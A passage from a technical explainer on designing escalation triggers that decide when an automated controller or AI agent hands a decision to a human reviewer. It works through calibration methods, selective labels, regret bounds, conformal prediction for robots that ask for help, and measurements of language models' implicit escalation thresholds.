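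The ranges account for chance variation in the number of errors. For the low and high bands, they lie entirely on one side of the threshold, so more data would probably not change either decision. The middle band's range extends slightly below $6.25, so the case for escalating it is good but not conclusive. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) argues that calibration matters most where the best action switches. The high band would be escalated whether its true figure is $300 or $500, so the waterworks should focus on the middle band.

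### One expensive error

Suppose that one of the nine errors in the low band flooded a building and cost $100,000. The band's total loss rises from $4,500 to $104,000, and its mean from $0.50 to about $11.60. This puts the low band above the threshold too, so the controller escalates everything, which costs an additional $45,000 per 10,000 decisions.

That may be the right decision, but it depends on a single event. One flood in 9,000 decisions is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 360,000 to 1 in 1,600, which puts the band's expected error cost between about $0.70 and $62. The break-even rate, roughly 1 in 17,000, falls within that range of rates.

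A log with no flood in it would be just as inconclusive. When an event has not occurred in *n* independent decisions, its rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. After 9,000 decisions that is 1 in 3,000, or an expected cost of $33 per decision. The waterworks would need about 52,000 decisions without a flood to rule out the break-even rate with 95% confidence. If a severe loss is physically possible in a band, a low average cost there is therefore weak evidence that the band is safe.

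The missing evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as records from other waterworks or an engineer's analysis of how a flood could start. Suppose the flood followed a change made while the tank was nearly full, and 200 of the 9,000 changes were of that kind. Their expected error cost is at least $500 each, and the rest average about $0.45. Escalating only those 200 costs $1,000. But anyone who searches the log for unusual features of one flood will find some, so the split needs a physical reason, which here is that a nearly full tank can overflow.

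### Bands, curves and quantiles

*Binning* sorts cases into bands, or bins, and uses the average of each as the estimate. It assumes nothing about the shape of the relationship, but the estimate jumps at the edge of each bin and is the same for every case inside it. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten cases per bin. That minimum is far too low when errors are rare, because the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of errors in the bin.

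*Platt scaling* fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the probability of an error:

*p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*as* + *b*)</sup>),

where *s* is the signal and the data determine *a* and *b*. The signal can be a model's stated confidence, converted to log-odds, in which case the curve gives the probability that the model is right. One such curve in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* has *a* = 0.25 and *b* = −0.45. It turns a stated confidence of 95% into about 57%, and 60% into about 41%.

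*Isotonic regression* assumes only that risk never falls as the signal rises. If three neighbouring groups of equal size have error rates of 2%, 5% and 3%, it merges the last two into one group with a rate of 4%. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes it as a form of binning in which the data determine the bin edges.

*Quantile regression* estimates a chosen percentile of the loss instead of its mean. For the 95th percentile, it penalises each dollar of underestimate 19 times as heavily as a dollar of overestimate. It is useful when losses vary continuously, such as hours of delay, and an operator wants to know how bad a poor outcome could be. Conformal methods, which concern thresholds, can adjust the estimated percentile so that losses stay at or below it at a stated rate. Quantile regression works poorly for the pump because 98% of changes in the middle band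 cost nothing, so the 95th percentile is zero although the mean is $10.

| Method | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Binning | Many errors in every bin, or a relationship of unknown shape | Jumps at the edges |
| Platt scaling | Few cases, and risk that rises smoothly | Wrong if the true curve has another shape |
| Isotonic regression | A thousand cases or more, and risk that never falls as the signal rises | Overfits small samples |
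| Quantile regression | Continuous losses where the bad outcomes matter most | Doesn't give the mean that the cost rule needs |

The figure of a thousand comes from Debian's *calibration.py*, a copy of the calibration code in the software library scikit-learn, whose notes recommend Platt scaling for samples much smaller than that. Before choosing a method, a designer can draw a reliability diagram, which groups the predictions into bins and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction, as scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* explains. The diagram will show if the riskiest decisions have middling signal values, a pattern that both Platt scaling and isotonic regression would hide.

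Platt scaling gives a probability, which the designer still has to multiply by a cost. Using one average cost for all errors can make the estimate badly wrong. In the original pump data, the 47 errors cost $1,138 on average. Using that figure would put the expected cost in the high band at $228 instead of $400, because errors there are more expensive as well as more common. Isotonic regression and binning can avoid this by fitting the recorded losses directly.

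Large comparisons favour smooth curves, though not every smooth method helps reliably. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments in *CalArena* and found that smooth methods did better than binning. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested 21 classifiers using log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Platt scaling improved predictions in only 49.8% of cases, while beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, improved them in 67.1%. Isotonic regression made predictions slightly worse on average.

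Strong classifiers often gained nothing from recalibration. Setting cases aside for calibration left fewer for training, which may explain part of the harm seen after recalibration. These studies concern ordinary classification tasks, so a designer should still compare the raw and recalibrated signals on held-out decisions from the controller.

### Outcomes that escalation hides

Once the trigger is running, the waterworks loses some of its evidence, because when an engineer cancels a speed change, nobody finds out whether it would have caused damage. Statisticians call this *selective labels*. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it at a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved. It could check a model that was stricter than the officers, but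 if a model accepted applicants the officers had refused, the company had no data on whether they would have repaid.

Without further assumptions, such data give only a range for the expected error cost. Suppose the engineer reviews the next 900 changes in the pump's middle band and cancels 30, and four of the others cause $500 of damage each. The band's expected error cost is about $2.20 per change if all 30 cancelled changes were harmless, and about $18.90 if each would have caused $500 of damage. The $6.25 threshold lies within this range, so the engineer can't confirm from the new records that the band still needs review.

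The waterworks could estimate the missing outcomes from similar changes that went ahead. This fails if the engineer cancelled some changes because of something not in the records, such as a strange noise from the pump. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the same problem for judges, who may know things about a case that an algorithm isn't given. The waterworks could also ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose chance of recovery went unobserved because of treatment decisions. It keeps those cases separate from the ones with known outcomes because the experts may be wrong.

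Random sampling addresses the problem directly, because the controller carries out a small random share of the decisions it would normally escalate and records what happens. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) proves that the share doesn't have to be large, as long as every kind of case has some chance of going ahead. Even a fixed rule, such as carrying out every *n*th case, can be enough.

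If the pump acts alone on a random 5% of the 900 middle-band changes, 45 go unreviewed. An unreviewed change loses $10 on average, while a reviewed one costs $7, with $5 for the check and $2 for mistakes the engineer misses. Sampling therefore costs an extra $3 per change, or about $135 in total, and each sampled outcome represents 20 middle-band decisions. Sampling is slow because it will catch only about one error per 10,000 decisions, so matching the original 18 errors would take about 200,000. In the high band, each unreviewed change costs an extra $315, and the sample should exclude any change that could injure someone.

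Insurers have the opposite problem, because they discover fraud only in the claims they investigate. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest predicted risk. Its model could get stuck on wrong estimates. Choosing claims at random, with higher-risk claims more likely to be chosen, appeared to correct this. A pump controller could likewise miss silent errors in its low band, which random audits after release are meant to catch.

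### How much a wrong map can cost

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* puts a limit on the loss from miscalibration, for an AI agent that can pass a task to a stronger model. Let *B* be the true probability that the agent will succeed, given the evidence so far, *B̂* the agent's estimate of it, and *L* the cost of failure. The agent escalates when *B̂* falls below a threshold *τ*. Regret here is the extra expected cost of deciding by *B̂* instead of *B*:

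regret ≤ *L* · E|*B* − *B̂*| + |*g*(*τ*)| · Pr(*D*).

E|*B* − *B̂*| is the average size of the estimation error, *g*(*τ*) is the difference in expected cost between continuing and escalating when *B* equals the threshold *τ*, and *D* is the event that *B* and *B̂* fall on opposite sides of *τ*. An estimate can change the decision only when *D* occurs. The threshold then lies between *B* and *B̂*, so *B* is at least as close to *τ* as to *B̂*. Each percentage point between *B* and *τ* changes the difference in expected cost by *L*/100.

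If the threshold is at the break-even point, *g*(*τ*) is zero and only the first term remains. The same reasoning applies to the pump with *rC* in place of *L*. With *C* at $500 and a catch rate of 0.8, an average error of 0.2 percentage points in *p* costs at most $0.80 per decision.

Whether the shorter bound holds depends on the threshold. An earlier draft claimed it held for every threshold, but the current version retracts that claim with a counterexample. In the counterexample, failure costs 1 and the break-even point is 0.75, but the agent uses a threshold of 0.5. If the true probability is 0.49 and the estimate is 0.51, the agent wrongly continues and loses 0.26, while the shorter bound would allow a loss of only 0.02.

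A corollary replaces the average estimation error with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure):

regret ≤ *L* · √(BS(*B̂*) − BS(*B*)).

This version also needs the break-even threshold, calculated by comparing escalation now with finishing the task alone. *B̂* must use only evidence that *B* takes into account, the stronger model must be equally likely to succeed whatever that evidence shows, and every failure must cost *L*. A designer can reduce the bound by improving BS(*B̂*) but can't calculate the bound's exact value, because nobody can observe BS(*B*), the score of a perfect estimate.

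The paper's own test violates the condition about the stronger model. On 257 programming tasks, the larger model solved about 96% of those the smaller one could solve, but only 56% (54 of 97) of those it couldn't. A threshold based on the larger model's overall success rate of 81% therefore misses the true break-even point, and the extra term returns. The pump violates the condition about *L* when errors cost between $500 and $100,000. Substituting the largest loss keeps the bound valid but raises it from $0.80 to $160 per decision, which is too loose to be useful.

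The paper also shows that expected calibration error, the usual measure of the gap between predicted and observed rates, is never larger than E|*B* − *B̂*|. A large calibration error therefore proves that the map is wrong, but the map can also be wrong when calibration error is small. Suppose the waterworks ignores its signal and assigns every speed change the overall average from the original data, $5.35. This map has no calibration error, but $5.35 is below the threshold, so the controller never escalates, and the waterworks is $34,200 worse off per 10,000 decisions than with the three bands.

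The same mistake can score well in real comparisons. When Manokhin and Grønhaug ranked their 21 classifiers by a measure of this kind, the top one gave every case the same probability. The Brier score penalises a constant map, but only slightly when errors are rare. For the pump, it is 0.0047 with the constant map and 0.0043 with the three bands. A designer should therefore also compare maps by the total cost of the decisions they lead to.

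Confident errors do the most damage. In a simulation, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* gave 30% of the failing tasks the signals of successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks the agent escalated fell from 47% to 37%.

### An index built by hand

A designer with no outcome data may be tempted to write a formula instead of fitting one. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, propose an index of "cognitive regret", which they call DRI, for deciding when an agent should continue, reconsider or hand over to a human:

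DRI = min(1, *P* × *S*/*T*).

*P* is persistence, which starts at 0.1 and grows by about 16% with each prompt the agent sends. *S* is the user's sensitivity, equal to 0.5 times the response delay (as a multiple of the expected delay), plus 0.3 times the refusal rate, plus 0.2 times the task abandonment rate. *T* is a trust level that starts at 1 and falls as regret accumulates. Below 0.4 the agent carries on as normal, and from 0.6 it must take protective action. Reaching a higher critical level, 0.8 in some of the simulations, brings in a human.

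In one example, an agent reminds an elderly resident to take medication. The resident takes 15 seconds to respond instead of the expected 5, refuses 20% of prompts and abandons 10%, so *S* is 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with trust at 0.8, the index is 0.27 and the agent continues. After five unanswered prompts, with trust at 0.6, the index is 0.56, just below the level that triggers protective action.

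These inputs measure how much the user resists the agent, not how much harm results. If the agent recommends a dangerous dose and the resident takes it soon after a single prompt, the index is about 0.06. A resident who ignores reminders because they have already taken the pills gets a high score. Silence can signal trouble, such as a fall, so the index may be a reasonable trigger for checking on someone. But the formula doesn't measure regret, because it never compares the chosen action with a better one. A designer would have to test the index against recorded harm before treating it as an estimate of error cost.

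The result on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents, doesn't provide that test. Almohammadi and colleagues applied the index to recorded runs of 208 scenarios, and the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or the index blocked rose from 84.1% to 90.9%. The runs had no user delay to measure, so they used hand-set severity weights instead, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4.0 for copyright. With these weights, trust at 1, and no refusals, the index reaches 0.6 at the second step for cybercrime and the eighth for copyright.

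The gain therefore reflects the hand-set weights and the number of steps, and is not evidence about user resistance as a signal. All 208 scenarios were harmful, so the test couldn't measure false alarms, and an index that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The gain was also confined to two models that already refused most requests. For the other five, the rate changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

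### Learning from approvals

A designer can learn the formula from a supervisor's answers instead of writing it. In *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, Ou (2026) describes a gateway that learns which of a software agent's actions a supervisor would approve. Ou assumes that each action in its context, *x*, has a hidden acceptability *f*(*x*), and that the supervisor approves it with probability Φ(*f*(*x*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gateway allows the action if the predicted probability of approval is high, blocks it if the probability is low, and otherwise refers it to the supervisor.

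The gateway learns quickly because it uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which similar inputs have similar values. If the supervisor approves writing a file to one project folder, the model raises its estimate that writing to a neighbouring folder would be approved. It lowers its estimate for a command that would empty a database table if the supervisor has refused to let another table be deleted. The model gradually gives older answers less weight because supervisors change their minds.

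Ou tested the method on a simulated supervisor whose tolerance changed abruptly halfway through 1,500 decisions. During the phase that included the change, the gateway decided 68% of actions itself, 97.3% of them correctly. A version that learned about each tool separately was right 69% of the time. Over the scored phases, the gateway asked 508 questions, compared with 940 if it had always asked.

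As a way of learning, asking only about uncertain actions did no better than asking about random ones. With the same number of questions, accuracy was 76.5% when the gateway asked about uncertain actions and 78.4% when it asked about random ones. The pattern was similar when the supervisor's tolerance never changed abruptly. Once the gateway is confident about a type of action, it stops asking and can't detect a change in the supervisor's judgment. This is the selective-labels problem again, and a few random questions about apparently settled actions would reduce it.

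The gateway also learns only what the supervisor approves, which may not reflect how much harm an error would do. If it allows any action with at least a 95% chance of approval, it will allow one with a 3% chance of refusal whether a mistake would waste a minute or delete a customer's records. A designer can correct for this by treating the predicted chance of refusal as a rough estimate of *p* and multiplying it by a separate estimate of the loss.

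## Setting thresholds and what statistical guarantees cover

A signal ranks decisions by risk, but someone has to choose the threshold above which the controller escalates. They can set it to minimise expected cost, fit a fixed amount of review time, or keep errors below a stated rate. The table applies each aim to the 10,000 recorded speed changes at the waterworks, where a check costs $5 and the engineer catches 80% of mistakes. Total cost includes checks and losses.

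| Aim | Changes escalated | Mistakes made without review | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost (escalate above $6.25) | 1,000 | 9 | $19,300 |
| Budget of 500 checks | 500 | 19 | $20,800 |
| Unreviewed mistakes in at most 0.3% of changes | 100 | 27 | $22,000 |

The cost rule is the cheapest because it minimises cost, but it needs good estimates of the error cost and the catch rate. A budget requires only a signal that ranks decisions and a count of the checks available. The error limit does not account for cost, so it lets the controller leave all 900 changes in the middle band unchecked, although checking them would save $2,700.

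A budget can also be too large. If the engineer had time for 2,000 checks, half would go to low-band changes, where each $5 check prevents an average loss of 40 cents. It is better to treat the budget as a ceiling and stop escalating when a check costs more than the average loss it prevents.

### Fitting a review budget

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) sets a budget threshold for AI agents doing simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. A small language model proposes each action, and a larger model takes over the step if the small model's uncertainty exceeds the threshold. The larger model takes the human's place, but it answers at once and the system always accepts its action.

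To choose the threshold, the researchers ran a small model alone on 100 tasks, which took 2,411 steps, and recorded its uncertainty about each action. They wanted an average of five calls to the larger model per task, or 500 in total, which is about one step in five. They tried each recorded value as the threshold and picked the one that would have produced the number of calls closest to 500. This method doesn't require knowing which actions were correct.

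In 400 test tasks, the system averaged only 2.9 to 3.7 calls to the larger model per task, depending on the models and the uncertainty score, because deferring changes the later signals. A small model working alone often builds on its mistakes and becomes more uncertain, so the calibration runs contain many uncertain late steps. Once the larger model can correct an early mistake, some of those steps never happen, and the same threshold produces fewer calls. Tasks probably also end sooner, since a version that called the larger model at random steps fell short of five calls too.

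The discrepancy is between 26% and 43% of the budget, though Piatrashyn and colleagues consider it slight. In a second environment, a grid world, the averages were closer to the target, at 3.5 to 5.1 calls. The researchers suggest calibrating during a warm-up run with deferral switched on, adjusting the threshold until the average matches the target, but they didn't test this. The error could go the other way with human reviewers if their interventions took the controller into unfamiliar situations.

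The success rate rose from 68.3% to 80.8% with Qwen3-80B as the small model, GPT-5.2 as the larger one and perplexity as the signal. GPT-5.2 alone achieved 78.3% and cost $45.21 for the test, compared with $16.25 for the two models together. Calling GPT-5.2 at random steps achieved 77.0%, so most of the gain came from calling it at all rather than from choosing when to call it.

An average budget also allows calls to be spread very unevenly. For some scores, the standard deviation was above five calls per task, so a few tasks must have used many more than five. Calls were concentrated late in the tasks, when the small model was often already performing badly.

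### Conformal prediction

A budget limits how often the controller escalates decisions to a human, but it does not limit the controller's error rate. *Conformal prediction* uses past cases with known answers to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. It replaces a single answer with a *prediction set*, a list of answers that includes the correct one at a chosen rate.

Suppose a canteen robot sorts rubbish into recycling, compost or landfill, and its operator wants the set to contain the correct bin for at least 80% of items. The operator takes nine past items and sets the threshold as follows:

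1. Score each item as 1 minus the probability that the robot's model gave to the correct bin. Suppose the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.85. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Find the quantile. With *n* past cases and a permitted error rate of *ε*, this is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up and counting from the smallest. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60.
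3. For each new item, put every bin with a probability of at least 1 − 0.60, or 0.40, into the prediction set.
4. Act if exactly one bin remains, and otherwise ask.

| New item | Recycling | Compost | Landfill | Prediction set | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks can | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | Recycling | Act |
| Paper cup | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | Recycling, landfill | Ask |
| Odd wrapper | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Empty | Ask |

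The guarantee holds because, if the new item comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The score therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, and whenever it is, the correct bin is in the set.

This argument doesn't require calibrated probabilities. A worse model gives correct bins lower probabilities, which lowers the cut-off, so more bins enter the sets and the robot asks more often. However, a 95% guarantee requires at least 19 cases. With only nine, the cut-off would have to use the tenth score, which doesn't exist.

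The permitted 20% failure rate applies to all items, including those the robot asks about. If the robot acts alone on half of the items and every failure falls in that half, 40% of its unreviewed actions are wrong. Every failure also counts equally toward the 20%, whether the robot puts a can in the compost or a battery where it could start a fire.

### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied this rule to robot planning with language models in KnowNo, the system described in *Robots That Ask For Help*. A language model writes four possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives a probability to each option's letter, A to E, so that the option's length doesn't affect its probability. Unless the prediction set contains exactly one option,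 a person chooses the correct one from the set, or stops the robot if it isn't there.

The basic guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, so the threshold set from any one sample can fall short of the target. With nine items and an 80% target, there is about a 7% chance that the threshold covers less than 60% of new items. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and a stricter internal target, so that the stated rate would hold for 99% of possible samples. For a stated rate of 85%, the internal target has to be about 89%.

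Tasks with several steps need a further argument. If each of ten steps independently had a 95% chance of success, the whole task would succeed about 60% of the time. The steps also aren't independent draws from one source, because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the task's score is 0.5.

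The operator calibrates on the lowest probability in each task and applies the resulting cut-off at every step. The lowest probability is above the cut-off exactly when every probability in that task is, so the guarantee covers the complete sequence. A wrong action may lead the robot into situations unlike the calibration data, but by then the task already counts as a failure.

The table shows two tests on real robots. "Questions" is the share of steps at which the robot asked for help, and each kitchen task had only one step.

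| Test | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting toy food, no help | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen tasks, no help | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for correct plans in both tests. A simpler rule adds options until their probabilities reach a fixed total. When that rule was tuned to the same planning success, KnowNo asked for help 14 percentage points less often. But KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting tasks, so it could rarely be left unattended. In a test without the robot, the system used GPT-3.5, a weaker model that was biased toward certain option letters. It still produced correct plans 87% of the time, but it asked for help 86% of the time.

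In the kitchen, the gap between correct plans and completed tasks arose because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen step. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) removes that assumption. Its robot samples several possible movements, predicts the result of each, and has a vision-language model compare the results with the instruction. The options include "none of the above". If one movement remains in the prediction set, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and demonstrate.

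On a cup-moving task, people intervened in 6% of steps with this system, compared with 16% when disagreement among several copies of the policy triggered requests for help. On a harder block-insertion task, the figures were 5% and 26%. Each spoken question counted as one step, however long it took to answer.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tuned a small language model with a penalty for giving a wrong action enough probability to enter the set alongside the right one. At a 95% target, the original model triggered a question at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced that to 12.7% of steps, and adding the penalty reduced it to 9.7%.

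*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends the rule to teams. The robots choose actions in turn, each with its own prediction set, so a person can see which one needs help. The planner also doesn't have to consider every joint action, of which there would be 10,000 for four robots with ten choices each. The guarantee covers the team's whole mission, again assuming every robot carries out its actions without error.

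### Controlling the loss directly

A correct answer can be missing from a prediction set without causing harm, just as a wrong forecast about parked cars may not affect a driverless car's path. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore control the loss from decisions instead. Their method has one setting, *λ*, which makes the controller bolder as it rises. In an escalation trigger, *λ* could be the threshold. After each decision, the controller observes a loss *ℓ* between 0 and 1 and updates the setting:

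*λ*<sub>t+1</sub> = *λ*<sub>t</sub> + *η*(*ε* − *ℓ*<sub>t</sub>).

Here *ε* is the permitted average loss and *η* sets the size of each adjustment. If *ε* is 0.05 and *η* is 0.1, a loss of 1 lowers *λ* by 0.095 and a decision without loss raises it by 0.005, so it takes 19 decisions without loss to offset one loss of 1.

The method needs a safe setting, *λ*<sub>safe</sub>, that keeps the average loss at or below *ε* over any *K* consecutive decisions if the controller stays at or below it. The controller doesn't have to become safe immediately, which suits a robot that needs a few steps to change course. After *t* decisions, the average loss is then at most

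*ε* + ((*λ*<sub>1</sub> − *λ*<sub>safe</sub>)/*η* + *K*)/*t*.

This limit holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses, but it may take many decisions to become useful. If *λ* starts one unit above the safe setting and *K* is 5, the limit is 20% after 100 decisions and 5.15% after 10,000.

The update also raises *λ* until losses occur, so the controller acts less and less cautiously until then. This is acceptable for a robot on an assembly line, where the method kept failed grasps within a 5% target in simulation by adjusting the conveyor belt's speed, but it is a poor way to find the threshold for fatal collisions. An escalation trigger would also have to observe or estimate the loss after every decision, which is difficult when a human has cancelled the action.

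Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a busy area among recorded pedestrians, with a target of keeping an average distance of at least two metres. With large enough adjustments, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision, but with smaller adjustments it collided. Even in the collision-free runs, it came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of someone, which the target allows because it is an average. A method based on prediction sets took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every setting, partly because the sets sometimes became so large that the robot stopped and pedestrians walked into it. The comparison used one video with a single start and goal.

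### Controlling missed requests for help

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, control a different error, the *missed-support error*, which is the share of cases in which the agent acted alone but help would have improved the result. They prove that, for a given limit on this error, the agent makes the fewest requests if it asks for help when the probability that help would improve the result exceeds a threshold. This probability is close to the intervention value, except that every improvement counts equally, whatever its size.

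Nobody learns whether help would have made a difference unless the agent asks for it. Under this method, the agent therefore always asks when the estimated value of help is above the threshold, and asks at random in a small share of the cases below it. The threshold falls if help improves one of these randomly chosen cases, and rises slightly if help improves a case above the threshold.

Suppose the agent asks for help in 5% of the cases below the threshold. Each of these cases represents 20 similar ones, so it gets 20 times the weight in the update. With a target error of 10%, a useful request in one of these cases lowers the threshold 170 times as much as a useful request above the threshold raises it. Asking in these cases doesn't expose anyone to additional risk, unlike the random sampling proposed for the pump, which adds unreviewed actions.

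The guarantee requires no assumption about the data, but the error can exceed its target by a margin that shrinks slowly as cases accumulate. If the agent requests help at random in 10% of the cases below the threshold, then at 95% confidence the largest term in that margin is 59 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which help would have been useful, and still 6 points after 100,000. For an agent with a few hundred such cases, the evidence that the method works comes from experiments rather than the proof.

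Kiyani and colleagues tested the method with three language models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics, and the error settled near its target. They first let each model decide when to ask for help, then set the method's target to the missed-support error the model had made. When the method learned the value of help from a numerical representation of the request, it asked less often than the model did in all 12 combinations of model and task. Using only the model's stated confidence was unreliable, and sometimes made the method ask more often than the model did. The help consisted of extra information, database queries and hints from a stronger model, so the results don't reflect the mistakes or delays of human reviewers.

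### What an average guarantee leaves out

Suppose a warehouse robot's trigger keeps its error rate to 5%, and 2% of its moves involve glass:

| Moves | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 400 | 4.1% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The robot meets its 5% error limit even though it mishandles half of the glass. If an error costs $1,000 with glass and $10 otherwise, glass accounts for $100,000 of the $104,000 in losses. The 5% guarantee covers the average over all items, so the chance of an error on the next item can be much higher, such as 50% if that item is glass.

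The operator can calibrate a separate threshold for glass, but this takes more data. A random sample of 400 moves would contain about eight with glass, and a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 glass moves. To get that many, the operator would have to label about 950 random moves or collect glass moves deliberately. Separate thresholds protect only the groups that someone has thought to define.

The counting argument no longer holds when the environment changes, because new cases don't come from the same source as the calibration cases. The error rate may stay within its limit, but only by luck. In *CoFineLLM*, a planner moved to a grid with a different layout and new objects produced correct plans in 98.1% of 80 missions, above its 95% target, although the guarantee no longer applied. The online methods can recover from a change like this, but only after some errors have occurred, so operators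 need to monitor for such changes.

KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly. In the kitchen test, the robot asked for help on 67% of the tasks. If people had answered one in ten of its questions wrongly, the share of correct plans could have fallen by almost 7 percentage points, from 87% to about 80%. The loss is larger with a weaker model, because the robot asks more often to compensate. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) notes that, because of this assumption, KnowNo doesn't address how to make its questions easy to answer.

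### Language models that choose for themselves

In many software agents, the language model decides whether to act or escalate, and the threshold is only implicit in its behaviour. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these thresholds in eight models, using records of hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments and film ratings. Each model predicted a human decision, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases.

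The researchers varied that stated accuracy to estimate each model's threshold, the level at which it escalated half the time. A higher threshold means more escalation. The last column applies the cost rule in reverse to give the ratio of the cost of a mistake to the cost of a check at which that threshold would be best.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
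| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

If a mistake costs four times as much as a check, the best threshold is 75%. The closest model's threshold was six percentage points away, and GPT-5-mini's was 22 points too low. The thresholds come from fitting a straight line to the results, so they can exceed 100%, which means the model would usually escalate even when its answer was certain to be right. These prompts didn't mention costs, so the figures show the models' default behavior rather than a failure to follow instructions. But a company that replaces one model with another could change its escalation rate drastically even if it keeps the same prompt.

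The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the stated accuracy and inferred each model's estimate from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its inferred estimate was as much as 38 points too low on some loan applications and as much as 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

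The researchers then tested two of the models with and without extra reasoning, telling them that a mistake cost four times as much as escalating. The table shows how often the models made the choice with the lower expected cost.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
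| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost ratio barely helped Qwen unless the model also reasoned at length. Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen on examples showing how to work out the chance of error from the stated accuracy, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of a check. Qwen then made almost every decision correctly, including on film ratings, which were not in its training data.

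When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the fine-tuned model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it correctly in the arithmetic. Its decisions were right about 84% of the time overall, but only 48% to 68% of the time at a cost ratio of four, where the best choice depends most on the exact accuracy. Training had taught the model to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own chance of error. A designer who has measured that chance on past cases can apply the threshold in a line of code, where it won't change with the model or the wording of the prompt.

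## Human attention, human error and delay

The cost rule treats the reviewer's catch rate and speed as fixed, but both depend on how often the system escalates a decision. In 2021 the French grid operator RTE ran a competition that built this dependence into the trigger. Entrants wrote programs to run a simulated power grid, and each alarm a program raised used up some of a human operator's limited attention.

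### An attention budget

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results. About 100 people took part. Each program ran the grid for 24 separate weeks in steps of five minutes, rerouting power or paying power stations to change their output. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. If any customer lost supply, the week ended in failure.

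A program could also raise an alarm and name one of three regions where it expected trouble. The attention budget, *α*, changed at every step:

- *α*<sub>t+1</sub> = *α*<sub>t</sub> − *κ* if the program raised an alarm,
- *α*<sub>t+1</sub> = *α*<sub>t</sub> + *μ* if it did not, up to a maximum of *A*.

Each alarm used *κ* = 1 of a program's budget, which held at most 3 and recovered by 1.5 a day, or about 0.005 per step. A program with less than 1 left could not raise an alarm. A program with a full budget could therefore raise three alarms in a row, after which it had to wait 16 hours to raise another.

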